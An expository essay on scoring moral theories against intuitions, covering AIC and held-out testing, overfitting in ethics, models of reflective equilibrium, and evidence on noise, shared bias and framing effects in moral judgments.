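Most moral theories say only that an act is right or wrong, with no probability attached. To give such a theory a likelihood, we can assume that people's judgments depart from its verdicts at some fixed error rate *e*. If the theory matches *m* of *n* judgments, then:

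ln *L* = *m* ln(1 − *e*) + (*n* − *m*) ln *e*

The best-fitting value of *e* is the share of misses. Like the scale of the weights in the softmax rule, *e* is a free parameter whose value no moral theory implies. Because *e* is the same for every case, a theory is penalized as much for a wrong verdict on slavery as for a wrong verdict on the loop case.

### Charging for exceptions

An extra parameter can't make the best possible fit worse, so ln *L* by itself always favours the more flexible theory. One defence is to score theories only on held-out judgments. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard method, cross-validation. The researcher splits the data at random into ten equal parts, fits the theory to nine and tests it on the tenth. The researcher repeats this until every part has been used as the test, then averages the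 ten errors.

The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, estimates the same thing without setting any data aside:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of fitted parameters, and lower scores are better. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that, with plenty of data, a model's best-fitting ln *L* overstates how well it will do on new data of the same kind by about one unit per fitted parameter. The 2*k* term corrects for this.

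Suppose Theory S is a single simple rule that matches 80 of 100 judgments. Its only fitted parameter is the error rate. Theory C is the same rule with exceptions added, and it matches 90. How many exceptions it needed makes all the difference:

| Theory | Matches | *k* | −2 ln *L* | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 80 | 1 | 100.1 | 102.1 |
| C with 10 exceptions | 90 | 11 | 65.0 | 87.0 |
| C with 17 exceptions | 90 | 18 | 65.0 | 101.0 |
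| C with 18 exceptions | 90 | 19 | 65.0 | 103.0 |
| C with 20 exceptions | 90 | 21 | 65.0 | 107.0 |

C wins easily with 10 exceptions and loses with 20. The break-even point is between 17 and 18. A theorist could well need 20 exceptions to gain 10 matches, because an exception that makes the theory match one judgment often makes it miss another, and then needs its own qualification.

Counting each exception as one parameter is only an approximation, and it can penalise exceptions far too little. Akaike's argument concerns quantities that can be tuned smoothly, such as a weight, but a theorist picks an exception from a huge range of possible ones after seeing which judgments the theory missed. In the worst case, each of C's ten exceptions names a single case. The exceptions then only record ten answers, yet C's AIC is still 15 points better than S's. With twenty such exceptions, C would match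 all 100 judgments and have an AIC of 42.

A stricter method penalizes a theory for the information needed to specify which cases are exceptions. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten cases out of a hundred, and the natural logarithm of that number is 30.5. The ten exceptions improve ln *L* by only 17.5, so S scores better by this method.

Testing on held-out judgments would also expose the memorised answers. Exceptions that each name one old case never apply to a new one, so both theories should match about 80 of the next 100 judgments. C would have the worse log-likelihood, about −54.5 against −50.0, because it assumes a 10% error rate and would be wrong 20% of the time.

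In very large datasets, AIC's penalty for extra parameters hardly matters. Agrawal and colleagues found that their neural network, with over three thousand weights, had a better AIC than the hybrid model with 22 parameters. If researchers fit both models to twelve million decisions, three thousand extra parameters offset their penalty by raising ln *L* by an average of just 0.00025 per decision. Held-out testing also tends to favour more flexible models as the data grow, because the risk of overfitting falls. Overfitting is still a concern for a philosopher with only thirty cases, but researchers with tens of millions of answers need another reason to prefer a theory that people can understand.

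### What a theory could have explained

A score of 80% might be excellent or poor, depending on how predictable the judgments are. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success at predicting whether a stock will rise, but very weak at predicting the movement of the Earth. They therefore measure a theory's completeness, which is the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

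completeness = (*E*ₙ − *E*ₜ) / (*E*ₙ − *E*ᵦ)

*E*ₜ is the theory's error on held-out data. *E*ₙ is the error of a naive rule, such as guessing at random, and *E*ᵦ is the lowest error that anyone could achieve from the same description of each case. The researchers estimate *E*ᵦ with a lookup table, which predicts each answer from other people's answers to exactly the same case. This works only if many people have judged each case.

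Their examples come from economics. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gambles, is 95% complete on one set of lotteries. In a later analysis of such data, the naive rule had an error of 98.32, the theory 63.75 and the table 61.87, so the theory reduced the error by 34.57 out of a possible 36.45. They also tested models of how people try to imitate random coin flips, and the best was only 24% complete. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several other economic models that are nearly complete, including one for average cooperation rates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

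The hybrid Moral Machine model has an accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 80.4% for a table of all the recorded answers. The model therefore achieves about 84% of the table's improvement over random guessing. This is a slight underestimate, because the table was tested on the same answers used to build it, which inflates its accuracy.

Completeness depends on which cases the researcher chooses and how the researcher describes them. A theory could be nearly complete when tested mostly on broken promises and unprovoked assaults, but do badly on a list of trolley problems. If the descriptions leave out what the agent intended, the lookup table can't use intentions, so a theory that ignores them may look complete.

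A theory may also be complete because it could have fitted anything. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) test for this by generating random sets of answers that obey only a few basic constraints, such as that people prefer more money to less. They fit the theory to each set and divide its error by the error of the naive rule. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness. A value near 0 means the theory can fit almost any pattern of answers, and a value near 1 means it fits the random data hardly better than the naive rule does.

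Prospect theory has only three parameters here, but its restrictiveness is just 0.29. On average it is 71% complete on answers that nobody gave, which makes 95% on the real ones much less impressive. The researchers also tried versions with fewer parameters. One parameter bends the value of money and the other two bend the probabilities:

| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
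| Money and both probability parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Money and one probability parameter | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Both probability parameters | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Money only | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Two of these versions have two parameters each, so AIC penalizes them equally. But the one that transforms only the probabilities fits the real data better and the invented data worse, so it is the better theory by both measures.

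A philosopher could run the same test on a moral theory by inventing sets of verdicts and counting how many sets the theory's best-fitting version matches. Adding ten exceptions that each name a case will correct ten misses in practically any set, even one decided by coin tosses. A rule against using people as a means can't be adjusted that way. But someone would have to decide which invented verdicts are worth considering, and the result depends on that choice. Perhaps no sane respondent would think an act better *because* it kills more people, but few other constraints would be as uncontroversial.

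Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, argues that held-out testing doesn't separate a precise theory from a permissive one, because researchers still choose which version of the theory to test by fitting it to data. She instead draws parameter values from a range that earlier research considered plausible, and fits nothing to the new data. Under this rule, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility theory kept 85%. Disappointment aversion kept only 3%, so nearly all of its success had come from fitting.

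Any deontologist who recognises several duties but leaves their weights open would find this standard hard to meet. They would have to say in advance how serious a promise must be to outweigh a given injury, and could not change the answer afterwards. A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally has already fixed the most important weights, though the facts about well-being remain open.

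### Overfitting in moral philosophy

Scientists treat overfitting as a methodological error, but Powers (2024) argues in *Moral Overfitting* that this concern has not reached the practice of ethics. She distinguishes moral laws, which help make acts right or wrong and have no exceptions, from moral models, which take the plain facts of a case and predict what is right. A model may be simplified or even false, like many useful models in biology. She defines overfitting a moral model as adding ad hoc parameters to it by sticking too closely to the data.

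Her main example is Kant, who held that we must never treat any person merely as a means, but also asserted that husbands are superior to wives. The principle has no clause about gender, and taken at face value it implies that unequal marriage is wrong. But the people around Kant found such marriages unremarkable. A modeller who treated their judgment as data would have to add a clause about husbands to make the principle fit. Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way. She points out that the added clause would also make unequal incomes and an unequal place in public life acceptable under the model.

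She thinks such a model has four faults. Its additions are unprincipled, and a modeller willing to make them can fit anything. The model then predicts new cases badly, and it is too flexible to reveal errors in the data.

The example illustrates the last fault better than it does overfitting in the statistical sense. Kant's neighbours would presumably have approved of the other inequalities too, so the extra clause would have improved predictions of their held-out judgments, as in the slaveholding city. A penalty for complexity can't be relied on to remove an error that nearly everyone shares. Powers's more modest point still holds. An awkward clause in an otherwise general principle should have made Kant suspicious, even if he couldn't see that the judgment behind it was false.

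Her description of current practice is harder to dismiss. Philosophers propose a principle, someone finds a counterexample, and they revise the principle to accommodate it. Powers found 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of a 2022 book by Kamm, many with variations. Debates about free will and self-defence follow the same pattern. The free will debate uses stories in which a hidden device would have forced a person to do what they in fact chose to do. Nobody in these debates has an agreed way of checking whether the latest revision goes too far to accommodate a counterexample.

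Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, has made this complaint about philosophy in general. In passages that Powers quotes, he describes overfitted models as having so many degrees of freedom that they fit almost any data "in a cheap way which typically brings no insight". He suspects that some recent theories of meaning are complicated only because linguists accommodated data that have another explanation. Jonathan Weinberg similarly wonders whether a few odd cases should have led most philosophers to give up the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In these Gettier cases, someone has good evidence for a belief that turns out to be true by luck. Powers doesn't endorse either example, and Williamson defends the usual verdict that people in Gettier cases lack knowledge on other grounds.

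### Can ethicists hold judgments back?

A scientist would respond to this by setting aside some data to test the theory on. Powers doubts this will work in ethics, because it isn't clear how to choose which judgments to hold back, or whether philosophers have enough good ones to spare. It is also hard to tell when a prediction has failed, since later events don't show whether a moral verdict was right.

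She is no more hopeful about two other remedies. Simplicity can break a tie between theories that are otherwise equal, but moral theories seldom are. Scientists are also suspicious of a model that disagrees with all the others, but in ethics people want to settle the disagreements between theories, and a majority vote wouldn't do that.

Her doubts about sample size apply to a philosopher working alone with a few dozen cases, but not to surveys, where researchers can write hundreds of new cases and recruit people who have never heard of the theory. How hard it is to recognise failure depends on what the theory is supposed to predict. If it is supposed to predict what people judge, a held-out judgment shows plainly whether it succeeded. If it is supposed to predict what is right, a held-out judgment is only as reliable as the person who made it, but the same was true of the judgments used to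 build the theory.

Powers prefers to restrict which cases count. A philosopher should revise a model mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the bystander at the switch and the footbridge case, where the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. It's less clear that the rule generates Kamm's Tractor Case, where a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for the five. If the trolley is turned, it hits one person, whose body stops the tractor. A moral law would have to get this case right, but if a model gets it wrong, Powers suggests that perhaps we shouldn't have tested the model on it.

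This would let defenders raise a theory's score by discarding its misses. Suppose the defender of Theory S decides that ten of its twenty misses are too peculiar to count. S then matches 80 of 90 judgments, or 89%, with no added parameters. Discarding a case after seeing the verdict is as flexible as adding an exception for it, but AIC doesn't penalize the discarding. Powers gives no test for when a rule is too complicated, and she admits that some cases like the Tractor Case may turn out to be very important.

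Restricting the cases is much safer if the theorist does it before looking at the verdicts. Einsiedler builds this into her scoring by requiring theorists to declare the kinds of situation their theories cover. A theory gets credit for ruling things out only in those situations, so a theorist who excludes difficult situations gives up some of the score.

### Prediction and accommodation

Thomson's cases worked as an informal held-out test, since Foot's principle and the rule against using people each failed on a later case. If Thomson had presented all four cases together, someone could have designed a principle to match them, and its perfect score would have been much weaker evidence for it.

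In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober try to explain why successful prediction can support a theory more than accommodation does. A theory accommodates an observation if the theorist used it to build the theory, and predicts it otherwise. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. Because overfitted theories tend to fail on new data, a successful prediction is good evidence that the theorist balanced fit and simplicity sensibly. If we can check that balance directly, for instance by computing AIC, it matters less whether the theorist used the observations to build the theory.

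On this view, a philosopher who revises a principle to handle the loop case has done something wrong only if they would have found a clause to fit the opposite verdict just as easily. As Hitchcock and Sober say in a passage that Powers quotes, the easier it is for a theory to accommodate any result, the less credit it deserves for doing so.

Philosophers of science still disagree about how to distinguish prediction from accommodation. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) notes that early writers counted a finding as predicted only if it was discovered after the theory was proposed. For ethics, it seems better to ask whether the theorist used the judgment to build the theory. People knew that promises should be kept long before today's theories existed, but a theory built entirely from cases about killing could still predict that judgment.

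Even a new case isn't an independent test of a theory if the person who devised the theory also judges the case. Someone who has defended a principle for twenty years may come to find its verdicts obvious. Rawls excluded judgments reached by consciously applying a principle, but that doesn't exclude judgments reached by applying one out of habit.

### When an exception is a real distinction

Morality may simply be complicated. Many deontologists regard the distinction between killing and letting die as one of the most important in ethics, though to someone who starts with the rule of saving the most lives, it looks like an exception added to preserve the transplant verdict. Powers accepts that a more complex model may explain more, but she objects to exceptions that have nothing to recommend them besides fitting a verdict.

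An exception that tracks something real should keep working in cases its author never considered. Suppose C's twenty exceptions are like this, and both theories maintain their success rates over 1,000 judgments. S then matches 800 and has an AIC of about 1,003, while C matches 900 and has an AIC of about 692. C lost on 100 judgments but wins here, because the evidence for its exceptions has grown tenfold while the penalty for them is still 40 points. Using AIC therefore doesn't require assuming that the truth is simple, and a complicated theory can win once there are enough judgments to support its complications.

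*Model Selection*, a chapter on the Akaike criterion, similarly argues that no universal principle favours simple hypotheses, and that scientists who appeal to simplicity are relying on background facts about their subject. There may be such facts in psychology. People quickly make moral judgements about cases they have never met, which would be difficult if their moral sense consisted of thousands of unrelated exceptions. It is much less obvious what fact could make simplicity a guide to what is *right*. Utilitarians often count their theory's simplicity in its favour, and they need to explain why it should count.

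Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy deny that morality rests on general principles. If they are right, every compact theory will keep mispredicting some judgments, even if all its exceptions are genuine. Persistent failure on held-out cases would be some evidence for their view, but noisy judgments would produce much the same failures.

### Scoring a reflective equilibrium

The measures so far hold the judgments fixed while the theory changes. In reflective equilibrium the judgments can change too, and critics have long complained that the method is too vague to score. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) responds with a computer model of the method.

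A topic in the model is a fixed list of sentences with fixed logical links between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept or reject. A theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The model scores each combination of theory and commitments on three scales that run up to 1:

- Account measures how well the theory's content matches the current commitments. It equals 1 − (*D*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of sentences. *D* rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication the person hasn't accepted.
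- Systematicity rewards having few principles with a lot of content. It equals 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², for *p* principles that imply *c* sentences, themselves included.
- Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives. It equals 1 − (*R*/*N*)², where *R* is the number of initial commitments the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted average of the three. The computer finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then finds the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The score never falls, and there are finitely many combinations, so the process always stops.

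One of their examples has seven sentences. Sentences 1 and 2 can be read as rival principles and the other five as judgments about cases. Principle 1 implies judgments 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6. Principle 2 implies judgments 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Suppose a person starts by accepting all five judgments. The judgments are consistent, but neither principle fits them all. In the simulation, the person ends up with principle 2, keeps judgments 5, 6 and 7, reverses 4 and drops 3. Account and systematicity are both 1, and faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)², or about 0.92, which gives a total of 0.99. Another result, with principle 1, is equally good, and the computer chooses between the two results at random.

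The person could instead have overfitted by keeping all five judgments, making each one a principle and rejecting both general principles. This gives perfect account and faithfulness, but lowers systematicity to 1 − (4/7)², or about 0.67, and the total to 0.82. The list of five would score higher than the single principle only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity.

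Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations on this structure from random starting commitments. In 95% of them, the step-by-step process stopped at a state with the highest possible score, and 75% of those states were full equilibria, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. So the process usually finds a state with the best score, but that state often leaves some disagreement between the theory and the commitments.

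Later tests were less encouraging. A technical report compared four versions of the model over many more structures and weights, and found that the share of full equilibria was rather low overall (*Summary*). No version did best on every criterion, and performance depended heavily on the weights and the structure. The report also identifies a flaw in the measure of systematicity, which gives a perfect score of 1 to any theory with a single principle, whether that principle settles one case or a hundred.

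The structures in these tests were also tiny. A reconstruction of a single article by Thomson on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences. Since a person can accept, reject or ignore each sentence, the computer would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at every step.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model to study whole communities. Every individual in the model was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly hard to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. If people with different starting points end up with different theories that each fit perfectly, we can't use fit to decide which theory to believe.

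The weights raise the problem of free parameters again. Beisbart and colleagues show that applying the method requires trading the three aims off against each other, but they leave open who should set the weights. If each person may choose their own, an observer could later pick weights that make many changes of mind look like progress toward equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues accept that the method might then seem quite arbitrary.

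Fixing the weights in advance would help, but account would still be a poor measure of success at the end. A full equilibrium has perfect account by definition, because the person has given up or revised whatever didn't fit. Faithfulness is more informative. In the seven-sentence example, principle 2 matched every remaining commitment, but only after the person had abandoned two of their five initial judgments.

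## Allowing for noise and shared bias in intuitions

Theory S, the simple rule, matched 80 of 100 judgments. The scores so far don't show whether the theory or the people were wrong in the other 20 cases. Anyone who wants a theory of what is right, and not just of what people will say, needs a rough estimate of how often people judge wrongly that doesn't depend on the theory being tested.

### Expecting more error

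In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) argues that the more error we expect in moral intuitions, the simpler the principles we should fit to them. He pairs each set of principles with an account of how intuitions stray from the moral truth. He then multiplies the pair's likelihood by its prior, which is its probability before considering the intuitions.

Suppose a simple theory has ten times the prior probability of a complex one, and the two agree about everything except five judgments, which only the complex theory matches. If each judgment has an independent probability *e* of being wrong, each of the five favours the complex theory by (1 − *e*)/*e* to 1. If people are wrong 10% of the time, the five judgments together favour the complex theory by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1, which makes it far more probable than the simple one. If people are wrong 40% of the time,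 the five favour it by only 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the simple theory remains slightly more probable. The preference for simplicity here comes entirely from the prior, whereas the Akaike criterion applies a fixed penalty for each parameter.

Hanson uses this to explain why people with similar intuitions can reach very different reflective equilibria. People who expect small errors and have no special liking for simple principles will take most intuitions at face value, while those who expect large, correlated errors will end up with whichever view they thought most likely beforehand, whether that was a general principle or moral scepticism.

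Hanson thinks we should distrust some intuitions more than others. He applies this to bioethics, where many writers start from the strong feeling that it is wrong to deny poor people health care. He suspects, for evolutionary reasons, that such feelings serve largely to show loyalty to allies. He would fit principles to our intuitions about other subjects and then extend them to health care, as one might draw a curve across a stretch of data where the instruments were faulty. He says this "might, but need not" lead to something as simple as utilitarianism.

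Hanson's blog post *Minimal Morality* argues that if the errors in our moral intuitions are very large, we should trust only the simplest pattern in them. He takes that pattern to be that it's usually fine for people to do what they want if no one else cares. For example, if you drop a pencil and want it back, it's fine to pick it up. From this he gets a view close to preference utilitarianism, which tells us to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. One commenter asked whether the pencil is a moral case at all. That seems a fair question, because moral theories disagree about cases where people want incompatible things, and a case where nobody could object doesn't tell us what to do in those.

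### Two compasses

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, credits Hanson with the comparison to curve fitting and gives a fuller Bayesian version of it. He keeps hypotheses about morality, such as particular versions of utilitarianism or contractualism, separate from hypotheses about error, such as that people neglect large numbers. The data are intuitions about cases and about general principles. If *T* is a moral theory, *E* a hypothesis about error and *D* the intuitions, then:

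P(*T*, *E* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*, *E*) × P(*T*, *E*)

The first term on the right is the likelihood and the second is the prior. The prior depends on background information, standards such as a preference for simplicity, and what Beckstead calls basic hunches about which hypotheses are plausible.

A good hypothesis about why people's intuitions err can save a theory that predicts those intuitions badly. Suppose a theory implies that slavery is wrong, but nearly everyone in a slaveholding city approves of slavery. If the theory is true, their approval would be very surprising if people judged reliably, but not if people tend to excuse practices they profit from. However, a hypothesis about error invented only to explain away a theory's failed predictions deserves a low prior, just as an exception added to the theory for that purpose does.

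Beckstead checks his approach against two extremes. If God were dictating our moral judgments, one wrong prediction would refute a theory. If our intuitions were like a measuring device that displayed "6" whatever it was pointed at, we could rely only on our priors. Moral intuitions fall somewhere in between, and how much we can learn from them also depends on whether their errors are independent.

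To explain why, he describes two compasses. The needle of the first can be off by up to 90 degrees, but it errs equally often in both directions and each error is independent of the last. Anyone who watches it for long enough can work out where north is. To make the second compass, someone reads the first one once and sets a new needle to vary randomly around that reading. This compass is better than nothing, because the original reading contained some information. But watching it for longer only gives a more exact estimate of that reading, which may be far from north.

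Each reading of the second compass is north plus *b* plus εᵢ, where *b* is the same every time and εᵢ is new each time. The average of *n* readings then misses north with a variance of:

τ² + σ²/*n*

Here τ² is the variance of *b*, which is zero for the first compass, and σ² is the variance of the random part. Suppose σ is 30 degrees for both compasses and τ is 30 degrees for the second. After a hundred readings, the typical error drops from 30 degrees to 3 for the first compass and from 42 degrees to just over 30 for the second. More readings cannot bring the second compass's typical error below 30 degrees.

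More data reduces the effect of noise but not of shared bias, which pushes many judgments the same way. The Moral Machine's forty million decisions give a very precise estimate of how much less players value criminals' lives, but hardly any evidence about whether players are right to value them less. We would need judgments with different sources of error to find that out, perhaps from people who don't share the prejudice or who have nothing to gain from it.

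### Twenty counterexamples

Suppose a theory has a counterexample that rests on an intuition, and the process that produced the intuition is right 60% of the time. Beckstead points out that this would limit the theory's probability to at most 40% only if we had no other evidence.

Suppose the rest of the evidence makes the theory 90% probable, so the odds are 9:1 in its favour over its only rival. The rival predicts the intuition in the counterexample. People will have that intuition with probability 0.6 if the rival is true and 0.4 if the theory is true, so the counterexample favours the rival by 1.5:1. This lowers the odds for the theory from 9:1 to 6:1, which leaves it 86% probable.

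What happens as the counterexamples accumulate depends on whether their errors are independent:

| Counterexamples | Odds for the rival, independent errors | Theory's probability | Odds for the rival, one shared source | Theory's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 86% | 1.5 to 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 54% | 1.5 to 1 | 86% |
| 20 | 3,300 to 1 | 0.3% | 1.5 to 1 | 86% |

If the errors are independent, we multiply by 1.5 once for each counterexample. But if a single source of error determines all twenty verdicts, we can infer the other nineteen from the first, so they add no evidence.

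Philosophers often defend a counterexample by pointing out that it has many variations. Some reject utilitarian views of value, for instance, because they feel that no number of headaches could be worse than a death, and anyone can write endless versions of that comparison. If a confusion about large numbers produced the first verdict, it probably produced the others too, so the variations may not show that the theory fails across a whole range of cases. Beckstead gives much more weight to counterexamples of several different kinds. If the twenty counterexamples fall into four kinds, each with its own source of error, they favour the rival by 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1.

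We seldom know how far the errors are shared, but unanimity is evidence that they are. Twenty independent judgments that are each right 60% of the time will almost never all agree. Even if the rival is true, the chance that all twenty favour it is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, whereas judgments from a single shared source would always agree. If we had initially given such a source just a 1% chance, twenty unanimous counterexamples would favour the rival by only about 1.5 to 1.

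Defenders of intuitions can reasonably reply that people may agree because they are right much more than 60% of the time. If each judgment were right 95% of the time, all the judgments in a set of twenty would be right 36% of the time. We therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether people are reliable or share a mistake.

One counterexample can also be enough, as in a case Beckstead takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Average utilitarians rank outcomes by average well-being. In Hell One, some people suffer terribly. Hell Two adds many people who suffer slightly less, which raises the average, so average utilitarianism implies that Hell Two is better. The judgment that it's bad to add people with miserable lives is firm and ordinary. If such judgments are right 99% of the time, this one favours a rival theory by 99 to 1, which is stronger evidence than eleven independent counterexamples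 based on judgments that are right 60% of the time.

### How often irrelevant details change a verdict

The 60% figure is only an illustration, and the real one can't be measured directly because nobody has a list of correct verdicts. Psychologists instead test for inconsistency by changing something that shouldn't matter morally, such as the wording of a case or the order in which people read several cases, and seeing whether the verdicts change. If two verdicts on the same case conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

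The best-known example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked participants to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the descriptions mentioned how many people would be saved, 72% of participants preferred the certain option, compared with 22% when descriptions of the same programs mentioned how many would die.

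Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Order changed the philosophers' answers about as much as it changed those of the other two groups. The groups had 324, 753 and 1,389 people respectively, according to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of such experiments.

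In their next study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether expertise reduces bias under favorable conditions. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of them had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

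Participants rated flipping the trolley switch on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). They also rated either pushing a man in front of the trolley or dropping him through a trapdoor. The average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from the good side of the scale to the bad side. The average for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 24% of those who saw the switch first rated switching and pushing the same, compared with 45% of those who saw it second.

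Philosophers also saw a version of the disease problem or a similar one about a nuclear accident. Among those who read about deaths, 79% preferred the risky program, compared with 32% of those who read about people being saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. The researchers found no sign that reflection, familiarity with the cases, expertise or a stable prior opinion made philosophers less susceptible. Ethics specialists showed a larger order effect than other philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists in that comparison and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

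Moral intuitions may still be useful despite these effects. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed the published experiments and estimated how many people would have answered differently under the other wording or order. In one experiment, a man lies to a buyer about a defective car. When participants read the version with a stranger first, 88% judged the lie worse if the buyer was a friend. When they read the version with a friend first, 66% did. She infers that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. The average across all the statistically significant effects was about 80%. She is inclined to think this is good enough to give intuitions some initial credibility, and she expects judgments about everyday matters to be steadier than judgments about dilemmas.

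But the 80% measures stability, and a stable judgment can be wrong. Citizens of a slaveholding city might have approved of slavery under any wording of the question. If 80% of people give the same verdict under both wordings and 20% switch, average accuracy across the two wordings could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on whether the consistent 80% are all wrong or all right.

The share who switch could also be higher than 20%. If 30% of people switch in one direction and 8% in the other, the two groups' answers will differ by only 22 points even though 38% of people switch. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparing separate groups can't by itself show how large framing effects are, and they tested the same people under different framings.

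*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a much larger review than Demaree-Cotton's, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same options in terms of either gains or losses. In experiments that gave each wording to a separate group, the wording shifted judgments by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. On a question that splits people evenly, 0.50 corresponds to a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the two wordings, and 0.22 to about 9.

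McDonald and colleagues say that Demaree-Cotton left out many studies and misread what differences between groups can show. Yet their uncorrected estimate is about the same as hers, and their corrected estimate is smaller. The two sides disagree mostly about how much instability is too much, which no experiment can settle. More than four fifths of the effects in the larger review came from the disease problem or close variants of it. Demaree-Cotton excluded the original problem because participants chose a program without saying whether it was morally right. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* excludes it too, on the suspicion that people simply fail to work out the consequences.

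Some of the more alarming effects may not be real. In one experiment, researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often". Some participants then condemned a student representative who often picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. The same review finds that several direct replications of work on disgust and cleanliness have failed and that publication bias is severe. It concludes that the evidence doesn't support an effect. According to the review, the order effects are probably real, although publication bias may exaggerate them too.

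Whether an order effect acts as noise or as shared bias depends on how the judgments are collected. If a survey shuffles the cases separately for each participant, the effects run in different directions and partly cancel out, though the resulting average may still be wrong. Everyone who reads Thomson's article meets her cases in the same order and the same words, so any effect of order or wording shifts all her readers' judgments in the same direction. Order also affects the verdict on the switch more than the verdicts on the other cases, so a theory that gets the switch wrong, as Foot's principle does, should lose less credit than one that gets the footbridge wrong.

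### Errors that experiments can't reveal

Shuffling the questions won't expose a mistake that people make in every version. Beckstead uses history as evidence of such mistakes. Past societies were confidently wrong about how to treat slaves, women, religious dissenters and many other groups. Philosophers made these mistakes too. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. Beckstead infers that we are probably making errors of the same kind.

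In reply to the objection that people in the past lacked facts that we have, Beckstead argues that people often reach a moral verdict first and find reasons afterwards, so when one excuse fails they look for another. He also thinks it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to be mostly free of such mistakes. But his argument assumes that we are right about slavery now, so history also shows that people can sometimes correct a shared bias.

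His other evidence comes from sets of judgments that can't all be true. In an example based on the philosopher Larry Temkin's work, two people receive painful but non-fatal electric shocks for nine years. Each step doubles the number of people and shortens the shocks by a tenth. After 199 steps, about 10⁶⁰ people receive shocks for around a fifth of a second each. It seems obvious that each step makes things worse, because twice as many people suffer for nearly as long. It also seems obvious that nine years of shocks for two people is worse than a fifth of a second for any number of people. But if each step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, the last outcome must be worse than the first.

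At least one of these confident judgments is false, and we can know this without agreeing on which. We can learn much less from the paradox about how common such errors are, since giving up just one of the 199 comparisons would remove the contradiction. Beckstead suspects there are many more such contradictions, because a handful of philosophers found the known ones in a fairly short time.

### Can we rely on priors instead?

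Hanson and Beckstead advise giving more weight to priors when intuitions are this unreliable. But a hunch that some theory is plausible looks a lot like an intuition about a general principle. In the example with five disputed judgments, the simple theory started with odds of 10 to 1 in its favor. A hunch justifies those odds only if such hunches are right about 91% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, as the judgments about cases were, the starting odds should be 1.5 to 1, and the final odds favor the complex theory by about 5 to 1.

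Beckstead accepts that judgments about principles are less reliable than most people believe. They may also share errors with judgments about cases. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers who had seen the side-effect cases first endorsed the principle of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen them second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate this result in the later study (59% and 62%), but they found that philosophers' views on another principle depended on which cases they had just read. Among those who had rated the trapdoor, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had rated the push. If the cases shape people's views of a principle, those views are not an independent check on judgments about the cases.

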